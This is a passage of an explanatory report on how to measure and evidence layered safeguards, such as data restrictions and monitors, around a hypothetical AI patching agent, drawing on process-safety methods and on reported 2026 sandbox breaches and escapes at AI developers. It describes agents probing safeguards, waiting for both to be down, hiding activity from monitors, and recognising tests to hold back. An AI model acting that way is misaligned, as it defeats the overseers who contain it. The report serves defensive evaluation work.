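The formula gives the risk that remains but doesn't say which safeguard deserves the credit for reducing it. To divide the credit, the evaluator needs the loss under every combination:

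| Safeguards switched on | Theft | Deleted backups | Flawed patch | Worst path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Monitoring only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Restrictions only | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, independent | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Let the risk on the theft path be 1.00 without safeguards. Monitoring alone lowers it to 0.20, a reduction of 0.80, and the restriction alone lowers it to 0.05, a reduction of 0.95. Together they lower it to 0.01. Adding monitoring therefore removes only 0.04 if the company already has the restriction, while adding the restriction removes 0.19 if it already has monitoring.

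Whichever safeguard the evaluator counts first gets most of the credit, because it has more risk to remove. Monitoring gets 0.80 when counted first and 0.04 when counted last, so a company that sells monitors and a manager who wants to cancel the monitoring contract could each quote an accurate figure that supports their case. The figures for each safeguard alone help a company decide which to build first, while the figure for a safeguard added last shows how much protection the company would lose by removing that safeguard.

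The manager would still be wrong to cancel the contract, because the 0.04 covers only theft. Monitoring is the only safeguard that can stop the flawed patch, so without it the loss on the worst path would rise from 0.2 to 1.

Measuring each safeguard by the ratio of the risk before it to the risk after it avoids part of the problem. Monitoring divides the theft risk by five whether it comes first (from 1.00 to 0.20) or second (from 0.05 to 0.01), and the restriction divides it by twenty in either order. These ratios stay the same only if the safeguards are independent. If agents that get past the restriction evade monitoring 80% of the time, monitoring reduces the remaining risk only from 0.05 to 0.04, a factor of 1.25.

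An evaluation should therefore report results for all four combinations of the two safeguards being on or off, for each important path. Readers can then make whichever comparison they need. A large gap between the measured failure rate with both safeguards on and the product of their separate failure rates reveals a shared weakness. Tests with safeguards switched off should run in a copy of the network that contains no real data. Five safeguards would produce 32 combinations, so in practice the evaluator would have to group them.

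The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, gives each safeguard a single number by averaging what it adds over every possible order of adding the safeguards. For the theft path, the restriction gets (0.95 + 0.19)/2 = 0.57 and monitoring gets (0.80 + 0.04)/2 = 0.42, which add up to 0.99, the total risk removed. This is a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the company removed either safeguard, so an evaluation should report it alongside the results for the four combinations.

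### How process engineers count layers

Chemical engineers face a similar problem when they decide how far to trust the combination of, for example, an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve on a tank. Many use layers of protection analysis (LOPA). The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Overview of conditional modifiers* describes LOPA as combining the frequency of a cause, the failure probabilities of the protection layers and the severity of the consequence, under deliberately conservative rules.

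The arithmetic is like the formula for the patching agent. Suppose a cooling pump fails once every ten years, an alarm with an operator's response fails one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The accident should happen 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The main difference is that LOPA starts with how often the pump fails, whereas a control evaluation assumes an attack.

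The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, so much of the work is deciding which safeguards qualify. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note by a process-safety consultancy, sets three minimum tests for an independent protection layer (IPL).

| Test | What it requires | Applied to the patching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The layer prevents the consequence when it works as designed | The data restriction passes for theft and fails for a flawed patch |
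| Independent | Neither the initial failure, nor the failure of another credited layer, can disable it | A monitor on a server that the agent administers fails |
| Auditable | Staff can check periodically that it still works | A monitor passes if engineers regularly send it staged thefts |

A safeguard can qualify for credit in one scenario and not in another, so the worked example keeps the paths separate. In Primatech's example, an operator's mistake starts an accident, and a safeguard that needs the same operator to notice and correct the mistake gets no credit. An engineer's approval of a patch has a similar weakness if the engineer has read only the agent's summary, because the approval then depends on the agent it is meant to check.

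The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the same institute, uses a longer list of seven attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Functionality includes responding in time, even when other layers have failed. A monitor whose alarms nobody reads until morning would not qualify against a theft that takes ten minutes. Access security means protecting a layer against unauthorised changes, including cyberattacks, so it rules out any policy file that the agent can edit.

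LOPA also limits how much credit some layers can receive. Engineers sometimes want to count a plant's basic control system, which handles day-to-day operation, as a safety layer. A podcast by Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, explains that the rules cap this system's risk reduction at a factor of ten and limit how many times engineers can count it in one scenario. The podcast's expert, Ed Marszal, adds that a hot standby (a spare controller waiting to take over) does not count as redundancy. Evaluators should be similarly wary of giving credit for a second copy of the patching agent's monitor.

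An evaluator could also apply the cap to restrictions that engineers built for convenience and nobody has tested against a hostile agent. If the evaluator credited the data restriction with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, its assumed failure rate would rise from 5% to 10%. The loss from theft would double, to 0.2 with an independent monitor or 0.8 with the shared weakness. The cap is crude, but it keeps the evaluation from relying too heavily on an estimate with little evidence behind it.

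### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

When one cause can disable several layers, Primatech's rule is to credit only one of them. The cautious choice is the layer most likely to fail, but the engineer may instead credit the layer that has to act first.

For the patching agent, the calculated loss from theft is 2.0 if only the monitor is credited, 0.5 if only the restriction is credited, and 0.1 if both are credited and treated as fully independent. The actual figure is 0.4 because the two safeguards share a weakness in this example. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* notes that assuming independence may be too optimistic, but ignoring a partly dependent layer is pessimistic.

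The beta factor is a way to give partial credit. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its partner. Suppose two identical relief valves each fail 1% of the time when needed. If they were independent, both would fail 0.01% of the time. If β is 10%, shared causes alone disable both valves 0.1% of the time, and separate failures add less than a tenth of that:

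P(both fail) = β × 1% + [(1 − β) × 1%]² ≈ 0.11%

The pair is therefore about eleven times as likely to fail as the simple multiplication suggests. A third identical valve would hardly help, because a shared cause such as corrosion or a bad maintenance procedure would disable it too. A different kind of protection would help more.

A restriction and a monitor aren't identical valves, but a simplified version of the calculation still works. Let β be the share of the restriction's failures in which the same cause also defeats the monitor. In the other failures, the monitor misses its usual 20%. Then:

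P(monitoring misses, given that the restriction failed) = β + (1 − β) × 0.2

If β is 10%, which is in the range engineers might use for equipment, the monitor misses 28% of thefts that pass the restriction, and the expected loss is 0.14. Theft becomes the worst path when β reaches 25%. The monitor misses 80% of these thefts, as in the example, when β is 75%.

An optimist and a pessimist may both accept that the restriction fails 5% of the time and still differ fourfold in their estimates of the risk, because the optimist thinks the two safeguards have little in common and the pessimist thinks a capable agent would defeat both. They can investigate this disagreement by testing the monitor against agents that start with the stolen access.

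### An agent can look for weaknesses

The most important objection to using LOPA for AI agents is that a hostile agent can study its safeguards, test them, and wait for a chance to get past them, whereas the failure of a relief valve isn't deliberate. This affects what the probabilities mean as well as how large they are.

Suppose an engineer's maintenance leaves the customer database open on one night in twenty, and the monitor is overloaded on one night in five. If these events are unrelated, an agent that attacks on a random night has a 1% chance of finding both safeguards down. But an agent that can see the state of both can wait for such a night, and the chance that at least one occurs in a year is about 97%. For that agent, the product of the two failure rates only determines how long it is likely to wait.

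The safeguards in this example have no common cause of failure. They are linked because the agent, unlike a threat such as corrosion, can choose when to act, so even a careful search for shared components would miss the problem. The company can make waiting less useful by hiding the monitor's status from the agent and by pausing the agent whenever either safeguard is down.

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and attack each at its weakest point. Above a certain level of ability, it may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For instance, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a state's hackers who can exploit flaws that nobody else knows about.

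Equipment failure rates also come from long experience with similar parts, and AI models change too quickly for anyone to build up that experience. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspirational "north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company says new kinds of complexity at each level of capability make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

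The objection weakens LOPA's numbers more than its tests. Checking that layers are independent matters even more when an adversary is looking for a password or server that two safeguards share. The probabilities are still usable if they describe the best attack a capable red team could find, given time to study the safeguards and choose when to attack. The calculation shouldn't use failure rates from periods when nobody was trying to break the safeguards.

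### Shared failures among alignment methods

The same difficulty arises with methods that try to make the model itself safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If disaster requires all ten to fail at once and their failures are independent, its chance is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, which is worse than using the single technique.

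They examine seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The table gives their ratings for each technique, leaving out the conditions they consider harmless to it.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the better ones | Very advanced or suddenly improving AI; early deception; emergent misalignment; work that is hard to check; dangerous generalisation |
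| AI feedback (RLAIF) | Another model supplies the ratings | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | As for AI feedback, but without early deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter concepts inside the model | Early deception; dangerous generalisation |
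| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but pursues no goals | High cost; advanced AI and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, then trains a stronger one on the results | High cost; dangerous generalisation |

"Emergent misalignment" is when a model learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. "Dangerous generalisation" is when good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations. High cost counts as a failure because it may lead developers to use a less safe system instead.

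The three cheapest techniques are human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. Every condition that threatens human feedback also threatens the other two, so by these ratings, adding them to human feedback protects against none of those conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition rated as a threat to both. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice for the most capable models.

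Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in familiar ways. Suppose the patching agent's monitor misses 20% of flawed patches, and the company can afford one more safeguard. A second monitor misses only 10%, but the first monitor misses all of those too, so 10% still get through. A crude automatic test is the better purchase even though it misses 30%, because its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's and only 6% of flawed patches get through both.

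The ratings are tentative because they come from argument and a reading of other research, not from tests of techniques in combination. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is inconsistent in places. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that models trained this way may be prone to both. The table's ticks and crosses also don't show how likely each failure is.

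Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring and other safeguards that limit harm from an imperfectly aligned model. They consider these safeguards promising additions because they differ so much from training methods. That is reasonable for a permission check, which doesn't depend on how the model generalises from training, but less convincing for a monitor that is itself a language model trained by the same company with the same methods.

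### The case against defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing disaster. OpenAI and many other developers say they follow this principle. OscarD accepts most of the case for it, but asks when money would be better spent on a single strong layer.

An evaluation may give several safeguards too much credit if they can all fail for the same reason, as a building's alarms, cameras and electronic locks can when the power fails. Each added safeguard also makes the system harder to understand, creates new interactions and gives an attacker more software to exploit, as OpenAI's package service did in July.

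Layers also compete for limited resources. OscarD argues that one researcher may achieve more by concentrating on a single defence than by doing a little work on several, and that some defences give much more protection than others for the same resources. A commenter on the post compares weak layers to a row of six children standing in front of a tank. Another objects that safety engineers don't see a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one, because even an excellent barrier can fail and they want another behind it. OscarD replies that a limited budget makes the choice unavoidable.

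The choice between one strong restriction and two weaker ones depends on how often an agent that beats one of the weaker ones also beats the other. Suppose the patching company can buy either one restriction that fails 1% of the time or two that each fail 10% of the time. If the weaker two fail independently, they fail together 1% of the time, so the options are equally good. If half the agents that beat one also beat the other, the pair fails 5% of the time, five times as often as the single restriction.

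But the company might be wrong about the single restriction. If there is a 5% chance that a serious mistake makes it completely ineffective, its overall failure rate is about 6%, slightly worse than the pair's. OscarD makes a similar concession about safety cases. A short, strong argument would be better than several vague ones, but any argument may contain a flaw nobody has noticed.

A safeguard that rarely stops an attack can still be worth having if it slows the attacker down or raises an alarm. In the example of repeated attempts, sending refused requests to the monitor cut the expected loss from 2.0 to 0.12 without making the restriction stronger. An evaluator who scored the restriction only by how often it blocks a theft would have missed that benefit.

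The patching company can make a different choice for each path. To prevent theft, it can move the customer database to servers the agent never touches. That single measure would probably do more to prevent theft than a third or fourth check on the agent's requests, and it would leave less to maintain. No single measure works as well against flawed patches, so the company needs several imperfect checks that fail for different reasons, such as automated tests, a monitor from another developer and an engineer who reads the riskiest changes.

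## What evidence earns that credit, and when does it lapse?

The 5% failure rate for the patching agent's data restriction was invented. A real evaluation needs evidence for the failure rate it uses, and that evidence must apply to the system that will run tonight, because an engineer may have loosened a restriction that worked last month.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to get is a design review, in which an engineer reads the plans and asks which barriers guard against each kind of harm and what those barriers have in common. At OpenAI, an engineer asking this would have identified the package service, which every container could reach and which could reach the internet. A review can find such a problem before the system is built. But it covers only the plan, and the real system may differ, as it did in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests.

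A check of the live configuration would have found that difference. A program can list every permission the patching agent's account holds, every address its servers can reach and every password stored on them, then compare the lists with the design. This catches a temporary permission that nobody withdrew, but not a setting that looks right and does little, such as a proxy setting that programs can ignore.

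It also misses bad decisions made on purpose. On 7 July 2026, AISI published an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. Engineers running such a search would have no reason to flag the open internet access behind AISI's incident later that month, because AISI had intended it.

Automated tests go further and try the forbidden actions. Before each night's run, a small program could use the agent's own account to request a dummy customer record, contact an outside address, change a log entry and delete a recent backup. All four attempts should fail. The program should also check that an action the agent is allowed to take succeeds, because otherwise a network outage could be mistaken for working restrictions.

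These tests are easy enough to run every night, but they cover only what somebody thought to list. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A test that only tries to reach forbidden files and addresses would probably not reveal such a leak.

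The most demanding evidence comes from having a strong model try to get past the controls. The company gives it the patching agent's access, a goal such as reading the dummy record, and plenty of time. The model may combine several small weaknesses that nobody would have listed. If it fails, it may have lacked skill or time. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how capable an agent appears in a test, so a red-team model stopped after an hour is a poor guide to what an agent that works all night could do.

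The model may also fail to escape because it recognises the test and holds back, a possibility that evaluators have to consider. A partial check is to put the same model in a copy of the sandbox with a known hole. If it doesn't escape from the copy, its failure to escape the real sandbox is very weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

### What a hundred clean attempts show

A successful attempt to bypass a restriction proves that the restriction can fail. If every attempt fails, we can only estimate an upper limit on how often the restriction is likely to fail.

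Suppose the red-team model makes n attempts to read the dummy record and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator asks how large p could be before a clean run became surprising, which by convention means less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 attempts with no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 3%, though the true rate may well be zero.

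It would take about 60 clean attempts to support the invented 5%, and about 300 to support 1%. A single success among 100 attempts raises the bound to about 4.7%. If the company then repairs the flaw, the system is slightly different, so strictly speaking the company should start counting again.

The bound applies to each attempt, and the patching agent works every night. To show by testing alone that there is less than a 1% chance of any of a year's nightly attempts succeeding, the company would need roughly 110,000 clean attempts. Moving the database out of the agent's reach would be better, because the tests would then only need to confirm that no route exists.

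The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and representative. Attempts by one model are neither, because a model given the same task a hundred times tends to return to the same few ideas. Suppose its 100 attempts consist of five plans, each tried twenty times, and each plan either always works or always fails. The evaluator then has five results instead of a hundred, and the upper bound is about 45% (using the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for so few results). Evaluators should therefore report the number of distinct plans and vary the attackers by using several models and some people.

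The attempts also don't represent what a stronger model would do. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), statistical predictions hold only for tasks drawn from the same set as those tested. A stronger model draws its plans from a different set, which may include an exploit that the weaker model never came close to finding. Increasing the number of clean attempts from 300 to 3,000 would lower the bound for the weaker model from 1% to 0.1% but provide no bound for the stronger one.

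### A safety case for the patching agent

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

For the patching agent, the scope might be one named model version working at night with the current policy and tools, on servers configured as they were on a stated date. One objective is that the agent never obtains customer records. The company could support it with these claims:

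| Claim | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account cannot read the customer database | The agent cannot obtain another account that can | A nightly list of live permissions and stored passwords; dummy requests that must fail |
| Code in the test sandbox can reach only the internal package server | That server has no route to the internet | Nightly connection tests; 300 attempts by a red-team model with full rights inside the sandbox |
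| A patch that would leak records does not reach production | The monitor and the engineer do not make the same mistakes | Staged harmful patches, sent through the normal review |
| If the agent starts copying records, someone stops it within ten minutes | The engineer on call can cancel its token | Unannounced drills |

The first two claims concern restrictions, but the third depends on review, because patched software can access the database regardless of the agent's own permissions. An evaluator who saw only the evidence for the first two might conclude that the records were safe.

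The case also needs an argument that these claims are enough to meet the objective. A reviewer who asked for one might notice that the backups contain a copy of the customer database and that the agent has a tool for restoring them. None of the four claims covers that route. The company would have to add a claim that the restore tool never shows the agent what it restores, and then test that claim.

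### Evidence without an argument

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers often leave out this kind of reasoning. One published sketch puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Going from "300 attempts failed" to "the agent cannot steal records" without an argument would leave the same gap.

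Their larger complaint is that AI developers mostly write safety cases after development, to argue that tests have found nothing dangerous. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues point to aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, with testing as only one step. They criticise Clymer and colleagues in particular for concentrating on the decision to deploy.

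A safety case written late can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. To avoid this, Feakins and colleagues recommend keeping a log of hazards from the start. They also want a named "risk owner", who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. At the patching company, that person would have to accept in writing that some flawed patches may get through.

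The criticism is convincing for restrictions, because the best restrictions are design decisions. The company can easily move the customer database before it builds its patching system around the shared servers, but moving it afterwards is expensive. It is harder to establish whether a better-made safety case leads to fewer accidents. Feakins and colleagues argue from established practice and a worked example. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that no industry has much empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

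### What OpenAI and AISI changed

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped relying on its existing restrictions and paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It examined each workload separately before letting it resume.

In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The Indian Express describes the practices it proposed. Those that bear most directly on restrictions and the evidence for them are:

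- Attack the sandbox and the infrastructure around it repeatedly, using checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from frontier training runs.
- Attack every service the model could touch during training, including stored copies of web pages.
- Track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Keep transcripts in write-once storage.
- Page someone and pause the run automatically when the monitor raises a priority alert.

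Using checkpoints as attackers makes the attempts more representative, because their abilities are close to those of the model the sandbox has to contain, but the attempts aren't independent, since checkpoints from one run may all miss the same route. The rule about services would cover the package service that failed in July.

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, eleven days after the September escape. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says that teams of agents had searched its research environments for weaknesses and found new software flaws and ways out of virtual machines. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences. It has since reserved computing power to run such attacks continuously and made them part of its safety cases.

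According to the statement, the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is useful evidence about restrictions and monitoring together, but there may still be routes that are difficult to use or that a monitor would notice. An evaluator therefore can't credit the finding to the sandbox alone. The statement also doesn't give the number of attempts, so outsiders can't calculate even a rough bound from it.

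The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues warn against separate safety cases for separate parts of development, because the parts affect one another. In its November account, OpenAI describes a review before a model moves to each new stage, from research to internal use to release. These reviews make sense because evidence from one stage may not apply to the next. For example, a model staying inside an offline sandbox is no evidence of how it would behave with access to staff email.

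OpenAI has also linked written safety justifications to a technical control over whether models can run. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification. Before the model produces output, the software running it must get permission from a central service, which denies the request if someone has stopped the task. If the service fails, frontier research stops until it recovers. OpenAI also checks continuously for models running outside the system, which matters because the service has no effect on a run that never contacts it.

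AISI reported on 1 October that it had changed the security of its frontier evaluations and that some work remained. An evaluator should give credit only for the changes already in place.

### What should cancel the credit

Since evidence describes a particular system at a particular time, a safety case should state in advance which events make it out of date. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives model updates, new tools and outside developments as reasons to test again. For the patching agent, at least five events should cancel the credit for a restriction:

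| Event | Why the old evidence no longer applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | It may find routes that the tested model could not | Repeat the escape attempts with an attacker at least as capable |
| A new tool or connection | It may open a route that nobody tested | Review the design again and test the new route |
| A changed configuration | The tests describe the old settings | Repeat the configuration check and the automated tests |
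| A known, unpatched flaw | An attacker no longer has to discover it | Give no credit to any claim that relies on the flawed software until someone fixes it |
| An unexplained alert | One of the assumptions may be false | Pause the agent until someone finds the cause |

The patching agent's job is to change server configurations every night. The company can't hire a red team each time, so it should repeat the automated tests after every change and save the red team for changes that affect a restriction. Engineers should patch the agent's sandbox themselves, because the agent reads notices of new flaws as part of its work and might learn of one in its sandbox before they do.

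An alert can also cancel the credit even when responders have explained it. OpenAI's responders correctly explained the port sweep of 27 June, but their explanation contradicted the assumption that the test was contained. Whoever closes an alert should therefore have to say whether each assumption in the safety case still holds.

An agent can sometimes keep running after a restriction loses its credit. The evaluator can recalculate the risk as if the restriction had failed. For the theft of customer records, this would raise the expected loss from 0.1 to 2.0, and the company would probably stop the agent. If the restriction protected something minor, the company might rely on monitoring alone while it repeated the tests.

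Some developers allow in advance for gradual improvement in a model. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer that covers a year of improvements to prompts and supporting software, plus a limited amount of further training. Once the model passes either limit, the developer has to write a new case. The buffer removes the need for a full review after every small update, but it relies on a prediction of how fast the model will improve.

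A fixed expiry date is a useful backstop for changes nobody noticed. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to update that framework if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk, and to review it at least once a year. A year between reviews is too long for a sandbox, given that OpenAI's July breach and September escape were about ten weeks apart.

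The patching company can make the credit lapse automatically. At the start of each night, the policy checker can compare the model version, the list of tools and the sandbox settings with those in the safety case. If anything differs, or the expiry date has passed, it blocks the session.

The company should also write the conditions for restoring credit before it needs them. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it didn't say what those improvements would look like, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Without a stated test, a company could restore access out of impatience.

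### Who should check

The engineers who built a restriction know it best, but when they test it, they are likely to repeat the assumptions they made when designing it. People who need the agent to run also have a reason to accept weak evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. This separates the advice from the decision, but everyone involved answers to the same company.

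Buhl and colleagues recommend that an independent third party review the safety case before it reaches the decision-makers. OpenAI took a step towards this in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will work within the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may get checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, and may talk to staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

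Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. As ITPro describes these assignments, none focuses mainly on whether the sandboxes and network controls work. The first phase could therefore produce good evidence on monitoring and still leave outsiders relying on OpenAI's own claims about its restrictions.

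The terms also limit what the assessors can learn and publish. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This last term is valuable because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

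In an NPR report carried by HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The objection matters for restrictions because an assessor who saw only the design and the test results would have been unlikely to learn of the warning that went astray at OpenAI in late May.

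To judge a restriction, outsiders need to see the plan and the live configuration, including every exception staff have granted. They need the number of escape attempts, the models and time involved, and the attempts that succeeded before a repair. They also need the alerts and the reasons staff gave for closing them. Much of this would help an attacker, so the company can reasonably show it to assessors in private, provided the assessors can publish their conclusions and say what they could not check.

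The patching company can hire a security tester who had no part in the design, even though it can't bring in four research organisations. It can give the tester the agent's access in a copy of the network and let them choose the night of the test. Its customers could then ask for the tester's report, the date of the test and a list of what has changed since.
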